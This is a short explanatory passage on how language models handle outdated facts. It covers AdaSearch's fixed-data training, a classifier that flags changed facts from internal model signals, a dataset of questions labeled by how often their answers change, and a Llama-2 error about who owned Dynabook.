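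AdaSearch's training does little to address outdated answers. It uses questions from fixed datasets and search results from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so it never penalizes the model for giving an answer that has since gone out of date.

A model's internal numbers can indicate that a fact may be out of date even when its confidence doesn't. Elbadry and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these numbers to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's training cutoff. On facts it had not seen, the classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.93, while the usual checks stayed close to the chance level of 0.5. The classifier probably picks up signs that a fact is the kind that often changes, such as who holds a coaching job, since the models can't have learned about events after their training ended.

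In a simulation where the system could check only 20% of questions, the classifier found 63% of the outdated facts. A simpler method based on how often facts change found 49%, so even a rough idea of which facts are likely to change is useful. To help develop this judgment in models, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, provide 4,031 questions labeled by how often their answers change. They found that models struggle to decide when to look something up without an explicit signal that the answer may have changed.

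ChatGPT applies a version of this idea by searching when a question would benefit from current information, but it has to recognize such questions, and some don't seem to be about current events. When Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat who owned the laptop maker Dynabook in 2020, it answered Toshiba instead of Sharp, although the change of owner came before the model's training cutoff.
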